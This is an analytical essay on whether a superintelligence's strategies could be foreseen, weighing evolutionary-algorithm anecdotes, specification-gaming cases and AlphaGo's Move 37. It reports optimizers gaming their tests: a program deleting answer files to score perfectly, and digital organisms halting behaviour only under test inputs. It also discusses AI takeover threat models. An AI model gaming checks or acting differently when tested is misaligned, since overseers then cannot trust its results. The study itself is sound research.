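# Surprising solutions found by optimizers as evidence on whether superintelligent strategies can be foreseen

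## What it means for a strategy to be beyond human foresight

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms people at every kind of thinking. Some writers on AI risk argue that such a system could win a conflict with humanity using strategies that people cannot foresee, or would not recognize as effective even if they saw them in advance. As evidence, they often cite surprises from existing programs: anecdotes from digital evolution, a published list of cases in which programs did what a task literally specified but not what it was meant to achieve, and Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. Critics answer that those surprises came from games and simulators with simple, fixed rules.

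Whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity is still disputed. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by the AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists this as one of three questions the book does not settle.

### Uncontainable agents

The surprising solutions come from optimizers. An optimizer searches many candidate solutions for those that score highest on a stated measure, called its objective. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, copies its best-scoring designs with small random changes and repeats this over many generations. Its objective is called a fitness function. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, and the objective is called a reward.

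Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. The term refers to foresight, not physical confinement, and whether it applies depends on the domain and the observer. For example, a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, because the novice cannot imagine everything it might play, but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it will not physically upset the board.

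In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, the agent uses facts that we do not know, so we would not recognize its strategy as effective even if we saw it beforehand. Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner. People in the 11th century might have thought of cooling a house by running river water over nearby surfaces, and anyone who had not would have understood the idea immediately on hearing it. But a sketch of an air conditioner would not have shown them that the machine could cool a house. They would have needed to know how the temperature of a gas changes with its pressure and how electricity can drive a compressor, and they could not have worked out those facts from the sketch, however clever they were.

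Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that when we do not know all the rules of a domain, we may also be unable to set a low upper limit on how well the agent could do in it.

### Three grades of surprise

People use the word "surprising" for quite different things in this debate, and it is worth separating three of them.

| Grade | Meaning | How one would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen | Nobody had thought of the strategy before the optimizer used it | Search the earlier literature and ask the designers |
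| Unrecognized | Experts who see the strategy before the outcome do not expect it to work | Show it to them and record their forecast before the result is known |
| Unexplained | Experts still cannot understand the strategy after seeing it work and studying it | Give them time, data and tools, and see whether an account emerges |

Only unrecognized and unexplained strategies bear on the strong claim. A strategy can be unforeseen even if any competent person would have approved it on sight, as with the river water. The air conditioner would have gone unrecognized in the 11th century, but a patient teacher could have explained it to a medieval scholar by teaching the gas laws, whereas no lesson could explain it to a chimpanzee.

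Two complications affect how one reads the cases. First, observers can expect a plan to work because of where it came from. A novice will trust a chess engine's move without seeing its point, so in a fair test of recognition, experts judge the plan on its content. Second, experts can fail to recognize a strategy in a game whose rules everyone knows. Such a strategy counts as unrecognized under this test, but it is a weaker analogue of the air conditioner than it looks, because the experts are missing what known rules imply many moves ahead rather than an undiscovered law of nature.

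### Why a better player's moves are hard to predict

The main theoretical reason to expect unforeseen strategies is called Vingean unpredictability, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Chess gives a concrete example. If you could predict the exact move that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, would make in every position, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot predict all of its moves.

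Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* sets two conditions. The domain must be complicated enough to rule out perfect play, and the predictor must work without machine aid. Questioning the second condition, a reader commented under the entry that a person with enough paper could carry out Deep Blue's computations by hand and get every move right. This is true, but the person would be executing the program very slowly rather than foreseeing what it does, and the principle is about limited minds with limited time.

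*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) recast the argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy's proof establishes at most that some strategies will be unforeseen, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. He defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and grants that statistical forecasts can still beat chance. He also distinguishes unpredictability from incomprehensibility. The proof rules out predicting every decision correctly, but someone might still predict most of them or exclude whole classes of action. The proof also doesn't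 address whether people can recognize a strategy once they see it. A club player can often follow a grandmaster's combination once it is played, even if they would never have found it themselves.

Yampolskiy also draws on computability theory, including Rice's theorem, by which no single procedure can decide for every program whether it will show a given non-trivial behavior. In an essay on what they call the prediction problem, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a related argument and point out that a theorem about all programs does not prevent us from predicting particular ones. By the same reasoning, no general method can verify that an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. But they add that whoever calls a system safe bears the burden of proof, and they offer a less formal argument that highly intelligent systems may still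 be unpredictable.

### Predicting the result without the moves

It is possible to predict an outcome without predicting the moves that lead to it. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident they will reach the airport because he knows where the friend wants to go and that the friend knows the roads.

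Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the point more exactly with a thought experiment. At each turn of a game against Deep Blue, you assign a probability to every move it might make. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both opponents, but you should expect the games to go differently. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to do worse than before, because it rated that move above all the alternatives, including the one you thought best. If RandomBlue plays such a move, you should expect to win sooner. Your beliefs about a capable agent's success therefore contain information that your beliefs about its individual moves do not.

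In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online resources for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could not predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish 17 but could easily predict that it would beat them. They expect the same of an AI that steers events in the real world, with its actions becoming harder to predict and its success easier to predict as it gets smarter. They are therefore confident that a superior agent would win, even though they can't foresee how.

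The forecast depends on knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. We know this in chess, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that we know it for trained systems. If a system's goals are just a summary of what it tends to do, then inferring its conduct from its goals is circular. If it acquired its goals in training, they may differ from the intended ones. In their example, a robot learns to find a red square in a labyrinth and then, when given red paint, covers the ground with it, because it had learned to prefer red ground. They also argue that nobody knows how to engineer goals into a system directly. Their objection weakens any confident prediction of what a system will do, including the prediction that it will be harmless.

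### Surprise without superior intelligence

Not every surprising program is an instance of Vingean unpredictability. Yudkowsky cautions that an agent can also be unpredictable because it searches a part of the solution space that people find hard to handle, while being less competent than people overall. He says most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

The caution matters for the evidence in this dispute because it comes from the person who made the strong claim. An evolutionary algorithm has no insight into physics or engineering. It tries thousands of variants, including many a sensible engineer would never bother to test, and occasionally one scores well. The result surprises the designers because they had not considered that variant. These cases are good evidence that people search incompletely, but poor evidence that a more intelligent system would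 have knowledge that people lack, because the algorithm had none.

### Arguments for and against strong uncontainability

The likelihood of strong uncontainability depends a good deal on the domain. In Arbital's entry *rich domain*, a domain is "rich" relative to our own intelligence if we cannot search it for all of the best strategies and its known mechanics do not let us easily prove that some outcome is out of reach. Tic-tac-toe meets neither condition, and even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

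But the example holds only for tic-tac-toe as an abstract game. The entry *logical game* distinguishes logical chess, where the rules of chess are the only laws of physics, from chess between people in a room, where a player can also bribe the opponent, drug them or move the pieces while they look away. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* generalizes from such examples, but claims only that we should give at least a one-in-three probability to being unable to contain a superintelligence, unless its options are about as limited as those of a machine that only reports whether statements are provable in standard set theory. The entry does not derive this figure, and the claim covers ordinary uncontainability, not the strong form.

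Yampolskiy collects the general arguments for and against the claim that a superintelligence's strategies could be beyond human foresight. One argument for it concerns domains we understand poorly. Human psychology is complicated, much of it is unknown, and the ways people have found to exploit it so far were often surprising, so we should expect more surprises. The other argument for it generalizes from history. People in the 10th century could not have set bounds on the technology of the 20th, although they belonged to the same species, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

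The historical argument has force, but the analogy is loose in one respect. People developed air conditioners through centuries of experiment, much of it slow and public, rather than by thinking harder about what was known in the 10th century. A system that uses facts we lack must also get them from somewhere. If it needs to run its own experiments, people may have a chance to notice them, but they may not have that chance if the facts can be inferred from existing data.

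By contrast, we understand some domains well enough to rule out certain strategies for any agent. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry with great precision and know how they arise from molecular dynamics, so we can be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. An agent could still get gold in other ways, such as buying it or using a particle accelerator, with which physicists have made traces of gold. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points to chaos theory as another limit, because in some systems a small initial uncertainty makes exact prediction impossible for any intelligence. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no trace of other civilizations, is a weaker reason to expect limits, since their absence would be even harder to explain if physics allowed faster-than-light travel.

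Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputes Yudkowsky's view that people could not check the plans an AI proposes. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that verifying a solution is much easier than generating one in virtually every domain of research and development. He also thinks it very unclear whether AI systems will understand many things about the world that people do not. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, guesses that Christiano considers verification generally easy and that their disagreements stem from this.

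The two sides may partly mean different things by verification. In research, verification usually includes building the thing and running it, so an 11th-century householder who was given a working air conditioner could have verified it by turning it on. Strong uncontainability is about judging the blueprint alone. Christiano's point is therefore most reassuring where people can safely test a proposal before relying on it, and least reassuring against an adversary that does not submit its plans for review.

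### How far a surprise should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare pieces of evidence. The odds on a claim after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of the observation if the claim is true and divided by its probability if the claim is false.

The following numbers are illustrative. Consider the claim that a superintelligence would have strategies people could not recognize as effective. Suppose that a given optimizer has a 0.95 probability of surprising its designers if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. The two figures are close because, as Yudkowsky's caution implies, optimizers would surprise people in either case. One such surprise multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and ten independent surprises multiply them by only about 1.7. Now suppose that experts examine a plan in advance and confidently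 reject it, but it then works in the open world. If this event has a probability of 0.50 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, it multiplies the odds by 10.

A reader who began 20 percent confident in the claim would move to about 30 percent after the ten surprises, but to about 71 percent after the single event alone. Matching the single event would take 43 independent surprises of the weaker kind. Published anecdotes probably aren't independent, because people collect them for being surprising, and such a collection would exist whether or not the claim were true.

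## Collected cases from evolved programs and trained agents

The largest set of first-hand stories about surprising optimizers comes from digital evolution, where researchers run Darwinian selection inside a computer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories that researchers had mostly shared by word of mouth.

### How evolutionary search finds loopholes

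An evolutionary algorithm usually starts from random candidates in a format the researcher chooses, such as a string of numbers that describes a robot's body and controller. In each generation, it scores every candidate, copies high scorers more often than low ones, and varies the copies by making random changes or splicing two parents together. The loop can run for thousands of generations.

The score is the only link between the optimizer and what the researcher wanted, so a design that scores well gets copied whether or not it does the job. Loopholes are also often easier to reach than the intended solution. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built from connected blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting as they fell.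 Walking requires several joints to move in coordination, and a partly coordinated gait scores poorly, whereas a slightly taller creature falls slightly faster. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici used physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors to test whether evolution would find the textbook way of steering toward a light. Many of the robots spun toward it instead. Watson and Ficici analyzed the possible settings and found that a very large share produce spinning and only a tiny share produce the textbook method. Spinning also coped better with high motor speeds and with differences between robots. A solution that looks ingenious may therefore have been found mainly because many settings produce it.

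### How the 2018 collection came about

Lehman and colleagues (2020), published in the journal *Artificial Life*, is a collection of anecdotes that began with a call to digital evolution mailing lists. The organizers received more than 90 submissions and picked what they called a "greatest hits" collection. The people who had run the experiments supplied the accounts and became co-authors. The first version, from March 2018, has 27 anecdotes, and a later revision has 32.

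The first version sorts the anecdotes into four categories. "Selection gone wild" covers cases like Sims's falling creatures, where evolution raised the score without producing what the researcher intended. "Unintended debugging" covers exploits of faults in software or hardware. "Exceeded expectations" covers legitimate solutions that researchers had not considered or had thought impossible. One team searched for the fastest gait of a simulated six-legged robot at every combination of foot contact, and assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground. The search produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. "Convergence with biology" covers results that resemble nature, such as soft robots with opposing muscle groups.

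Most discussion of AI risk draws on the first two categories. The legitimate surprises matter at least as much for judging whether strategies can be foreseen, because a strategy that defeats people has to actually work, not just score well on a flawed measure.

### Exploits in software

GenProg uses evolution to repair other programs. The user writes tests, and the fitness of a candidate repair is the number of tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

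In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were clearly broken when the researchers read them. One program had deleted the text files. The test function gave perfect scores when the files were missing, so that program and its peers all received them.

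Nobody foresaw either exploit, but a person who saw one could recognize that it would work. For example, a programmer shown the test and the empty-list program together would see almost at once that the program would pass.

Another exploit comes from a graduate AI class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. The students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe against each other on an infinitely large board. One entry, an evolved neural network that could output enormous coordinates, won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their internal copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

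Nobody foresaw this strategy, but whether an observer would have recognized it as a good one depends on what they knew. Someone who knew only the rules of the game would have called the far-away move pointless because, like the 11th-century householder looking at a sketch of an air conditioner, they lacked a fact they needed. A student who had written one of the losing programs could have found that fact in their own code. The network received only the board as input, with no information about its opponents' memory, and evolution kept the move because it won.

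William Punch worked with physicists who wanted a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, something like a buckyball (a hollow cage of carbon). The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms, and lower energy meant higher fitness. The search got an excellent score by putting all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their model to forbid this, but the next run found another arrangement with an excellent score that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

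The experts did not foresee the carbon results but judged them correctly on sight. They knew real atoms could not behave this way, and they had overlooked what their formula implied in a situation no chemist would consider.

### Thompson's evolved chip

Adrian Thompson's circuit is the best evidence in the collection for the strong claim, partly because it evolved on a physical chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed it 100 cells but no clock or external timing components. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds and the waves repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, so the circuit had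 to distinguish periods about 100,000 times longer than its cells' delays, which many people thought would be impossible.

The population held 50 circuits, each described by a string of 1,800 bits. To test each circuit, the computer configured the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Over 5,000 generations, this comes to about 250,000 five-second tests, or two weeks. By around generation 4,100, the best circuit had no visible defects.

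Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed by fixing cells at constant values and keeping each change that didn't worsen its performance. Only 32 cells were left unfixed. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse. He suggested that they might influence neighboring cells through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

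Thompson's circuit was less fragile than retellings tend to suggest. He found that it worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved and began to make brief errors outside it, while Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7 percent of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score.

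Later analysis explained much but not all of the circuit. The investigators measured its power consumption, simulated it and rebuilt it from separate chips. They found that the circuit goes completely still within 20 nanoseconds of the start of each high pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end its output reflects how long the pulse lasted. They traced how the cells turn a small difference at the end of the pulse into a steady output. They also found that the apparently disconnected cells lie along wires whose timing was critical, which accounts for their influence. They could not find the physical property that stored the length of the pulse, but guessed that it was a stray capacitance that slowly charges or discharges. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit reproduced the behavior.

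So the circuit was unforeseen and remains partly unexplained. Designers probably would not have recognized it as a solution either, since its wiring diagram would have given them little reason to expect it to work, though nobody asked them for a forecast. The circuit also used a physical effect its maker did not know about, which makes it the closest match in the collection to the air conditioner.

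The match is imperfect because the evolutionary algorithm that produced the circuit contained no theory of the effect and needed a quarter of a million trials on the actual chip to exploit it. The case shows that physical effects unknown to the designer can be useful, but not that a reasoner could find them without experiments.

### Krakovna's list of specification gaming

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, started a public list of examples in April 2018 with about 30 cases, most of them from earlier collections. She includes only specification gaming, meaning behavior that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, so a solution that is merely surprising or poor does not qualify. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, put the number of cases at around 60, and Krakovna puts it at over 70 in AI Impacts' *Interview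 with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*.

Her list and the 2018 collection are not independent. In one copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, 14 of about 60 entries credit Lehman and colleagues. The sources also vary widely in quality, from published experiments to a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back.

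In one of the best-known cases, a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. To help it learn, they rewarded partial progress, including a fixed bonus when the bottom face of the red block was more than 3 centimeters high. The bottom face is that high when the red block sits on the blue one, but also when the red block lies upside down on the table. The agent learned to flip the block. Stacking it upside down on the blue block would have earned the same bonus but taken more work. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

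The other entry comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company trained an agent on CoastRunners, a video game in which the player is meant to finish a boat race quickly. The agent received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

Researchers call such intermediate rewards shaping, and a known method makes them safe. The designer gives each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, such as the distance covered along the course. The reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). (If later rewards count for less, the designer multiplies the first term by the discount factor.) A boat that goes around in a circle returns to its original potential, so its gains and losses cancel. Hitting the green blocks added reward each time, and no later loss offset it, so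 every lap increased the total and enough laps earned more than finishing.

Both exploits were unforeseen, but anyone who saw the reward function and the trick together would understand why it paid.

### What the number of cases adds

Krakovna has found that people who hear a single example tend to reply that the designer could just close the loophole. She argues that any one loophole can look obvious afterwards, but 50 of them do not. This is a good argument against the belief that a careful person can write a correct objective on the first try. It is a much weaker argument for strong uncontainability, because an engineer would accept each of these tricks on sight, and strong uncontainability concerns strategies that an engineer would reject even after seeing them.

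Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and published the best, and nobody counted the runs in which an optimizer did roughly what its designers expected. They acknowledge this gap and suggest surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised. They also describe an opposite bias, in which the ordinary literature leaves out most surprises because researchers usually report only their final, successful experiments and treat exploits as bugs to fix. Nobody knows the size of either bias. A few verified cases are enough to establish that optimizers surprise competent people, but estimating how often they do so would require a count of the unsurprising runs.

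A sceptic can also say that researchers understood nearly all of these cases once they looked. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened, and ask readers not to be too hard on the original experimenters. Their warning is a fair answer to anyone who says the experimenters should have predicted the results, but it does not support the strong claim. Among the cases described here, only the chip comes close to supporting that claim.

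### Patching and experience

Most of the loopholes could be fixed, and GenProg eventually produced correct repairs after its users changed the fitness function or banned certain behaviors. But a first patch often led to a second exploit, as it did with the carbon atoms. Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump and scored them on the maximum height of their center of gravity. Some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored them on how high their initially lowest block rose above the ground, and some evolved into long poles with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their foot into the air.

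Charles Ofria wanted to remove every mutation that made his digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, copy faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted those that copied faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs, which were always the same. After he randomized the inputs, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each family line and deleting any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

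Patching worked for Ofria, but he could observe every organism and lost only time when an attempt failed. A developer who deploys a system in the world may have neither advantage.

Patching also has a theoretical limit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) analyzes when a proxy reward, the one a system optimizes, is "unhackable" with respect to the true reward. Roughly, this means that no change in behavior can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. When an agent can adopt any rule for choosing actions, including randomized ones, a proxy that does not rank all these rules exactly as the true reward does is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. An imperfect objective will therefore leave some room for gaming even after many patches. The theorem does not show that an optimizer will find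 the remaining loopholes or that they will do much harm, and the paper also proves that useful unhackable pairs exist when the agent has only a finite set of rules to choose from.

According to Lehman and colleagues, experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, although new simulations still surprise them. The anecdotes therefore partly reflect inexperience with a particular kind of optimizer. This may offer little reassurance about a superintelligence, because the researchers got their intuitions from many harmless failures, and people may not get many of those with a system smarter than they are.

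### Whether simulator bugs matter outside simulators

Many entries depend on faults in a game or a physics engine. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A natural objection is that the real world has no such bugs.

Krakovna and colleagues reply that the underlying problem is the designer's false assumption about how the simulator behaves, and that designers of real systems make such assumptions too. Their example is an AI system that manages traffic. Its designers might assume, perhaps without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a capable enough agent could find one.

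The few physical cases support them. Besides Thompson's chip, the list includes a circuit that was supposed to evolve into an oscillator, a device that generates its own regular signal. Instead, it became a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

The reply supports the claim that real-world strategies can be unforeseen, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they can go unrecognized. A security engineer would understand a security hole in traffic software from a written description, and the same is true of most faults in things people have built.

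### What the authors concluded

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution and that evolution is inherently creative. They make a narrower point about AI safety, that the anecdotes illustrate how hard it is to predict what behavior an incentive scheme will encourage. They advise practitioners to regularly inspect their simulated solutions and to search for exploits as an adversary would. That advice only makes sense if people can usually recognize an exploit when they see one.

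Krakovna and colleagues also write about the difficulty of specifying tasks, and they place the flipped Lego block and Move 37 on one spectrum, ordered by how correct the specification was. They expect the problem to get harder, because a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. But a loophole that is too intricate to foresee can still be easy to understand once someone points it out, and neither group argues that people would fail to recognize such strategies. In the AI Impacts interview, Krakovna calls the evidence for specification gaming strong and the evidence that AI systems will seek power quite uncertain.

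## Move 37 and what later study of Go showed

Most of the collected cases exploited a flaw in the objective, but Move 37 did not. The objective of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, was to win, which was also what its designers wanted. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and a player captures enemy stones by surrounding them completely. The people watching Move 37 included professionals who had studied the game since childhood, so their surprise is harder to attribute to inexperience.

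### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, far too many to check. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) explains how AlphaGo narrowed the search. The program first learned from games between human experts which moves were plausible. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won.

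Two neural networks guided its play. A policy network gave each legal move a probability, and a value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. A tree search combined them by running many simulations. In each one, the program followed a line of play from the current position, evaluated where it led, and updated its estimates for the moves along the way. Programs of this kind choose which move to explore next by a score such as

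score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the current estimate of the move's chance of winning, P is the probability the policy network gives it, N is the number of simulations run from the position, n is the number of those that tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as more simulations try the move and grows as they try other moves. When the search ends, the program plays the move it tried most often.

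Google announced after the match that Move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. An invented example shows how a search could still select such a move. Suppose the exploration constant c is 5, a familiar move has a probability of 0.5, and an unusual move has a probability of 0.0001. Both start with an estimated winning chance of 50 percent. The search explores the familiar move first, but after about 5,000 simulations the unusual move has the higher score. If the value network then rates the unusual move at 55 percent, that move receives nearly all the later simulations and becomes the most explored after about 10,000 in total. A low probability therefore delays the exploration of a move, but a long enough search can still select it.

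### The move and the game

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, in Seoul in March 2016 and won four of the five games. Move 37 came in the second game. Lee had just placed a stone on the fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo placed its own diagonally next to it, on the fifth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent toward the edge. Players conventionally used it only on the third or fourth line, because higher up it gives the opponent too much territory along the side.

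*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes accounts from two members of the AlphaGo team. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalls that shocked Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching in London, where a colleague who knew both Go and the program was explaining the game. The colleague paused, taken aback, and the group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan could be. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply to the move and resigned after 211 moves.

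Fan Hui, the European champion, changed his mind much sooner. He had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised DeepMind. According to Cade Metz's report for Wired, reproduced on cur.at, the move puzzled him at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the rest of the position. His months with the program may have helped. Nobody asked the experts for a forecast before the result was known, so these reactions are only a rough test of recognition. They suggest that good players could at first take the move for an error, and that at least one quickly saw its point.

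Accounts also differ on how much the move mattered. Hassabis calls it decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. But the main developer of KataGo, a stronger program that appeared in 2019, says that the program's estimate of the position hardly changes over Move 37 and the next few moves, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options about as good. A recent KataGo policy network gives the move a probability of around 25 percent before any search. The figure of 1 in 10,000 therefore measured the habits of human players in 2016, not how deep the move was or how much it improved AlphaGo's chances.

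### Yudkowsky's argument and his correction

*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) argues from the first games that professionals saw AlphaGo's moves and still missed their strength. High-ranking players who analyzed games 1 and 2 thought that Lee was doing well for much of the time and that AlphaGo gained the advantage later. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee's chances had been falling steadily and that the analysts had misread the board. AlphaGo maximized its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points, so its advantage did not have to appear as extra territory.

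He concluded that AlphaGo was uncontainable in the ordinary sense because it considered moves that professionals had not. He concluded that it was also strongly uncontainable, on a small scale, because professionals lacked the knowledge to forecast a move's consequences even after seeing it. He conceded that Go has fixed and fully known rules, and expected larger effects in domains that people understand less well.

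Yudkowsky also wrote that if you think X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, you should conclude that you have misjudged one of them. Then AlphaGo lost game 4 after a run of bad-looking moves that really were bad. He added a note to the post saying that this loss had "at least partially invalidated" it. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", playing many strange moves that were too clever for people to follow and a few that were mistakes. He added that the apparent closeness of the games might be a quirk of the search algorithm. He also suggested that there may be a wider range than he had thought in which a machine is partly superhuman but people can still understand, exploit and sometimes beat it.

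His correction weakens the argument because strange moves are not always strong. Experts who call a strange move a mistake are sometimes right, so the professionals' doubts about AlphaGo's moves do not by themselves show that they failed to recognize good ones. To support strong uncontainability, he needs examples of moves that experts considered and rejected but that stronger programs have confirmed as good. He said at the time that settling what had happened might take several years and better programs.

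### Move 78

Lee won game 4 with a surprise of his own. He took territory at the corners and sides while AlphaGo built influence in the center, which he then had to break into to stay in the game. Commentators had begun to think he was losing when, at move 78, he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's. Gu Li, another top professional, said he had not foreseen the move at all. Google put the chance of it being played at 1 in 10,000, the same as for Move 37.

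AlphaGo answered badly. Its estimated chance of winning was about 70 percent at move 79 but collapsed at move 87, and it then played a series of very poor moves. A likely explanation is that its search had hardly explored Lee's move. A search that concentrates on plausible continuations can miss an important one that looks implausible. In the invented example above, the search did not try the unusual move in the first 5,000 simulations. Deeper in the tree, where each position receives far fewer simulations, it might never try such a move.

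Move 78 shows that an unforeseen move can come from the side that is losing the match. Lee only needed to find a line that AlphaGo had neglected, which he could do without being the stronger player overall. Yudkowsky gave the same caution about surprising algorithms.

### Whether professionals caught up

If moves like Move 37 depended on knowledge that people cannot acquire, professional play should have changed little, apart from some copying. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested this on more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, looking at the first 60 moves of each game. For each human move, KataGo chose the move it would have played instead and estimated the chance of winning after each. A smaller gap between the two estimates counted as a better human decision.

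Decision quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to depart from all previously recorded games after fewer moves. Before superhuman programs, the first new move in a game was on average about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse.

Shin and colleagues checked whether the players had simply memorized the programs' moves. When they removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point 99 percent of games had left all recorded sequences, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. Memorization therefore can't be the whole explanation. The timing makes it likely that the programs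 caused the gain, though the study does not prove it.

A later study suggests that the learning has limits. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured "strategic tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when one move can affect the fate of many areas at once. To calculate it, the study treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. The link between two points depends on how far KataGo's forecasts of who will own them shift together when a stone is added at random. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links.

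Tension in professional games peaked in 2016–2019, then settled above its earlier level and close to that of a strong program. The players' habits on distance, contact and closeness to the edge had not moved toward those of the tournament programs, so they did not reach this level by copying where programs put their stones. They still handled complex positions less well than the programs did. In balanced games, the players' error rate rose steadily through the late middle game, while the programs' rate seemed to stay low.

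AI's role in this change is less clear than the study's title implies, because the rise began after 2008. The best programs of that period could beat top professionals only with a head start of several stones, so professionals probably learned little from them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

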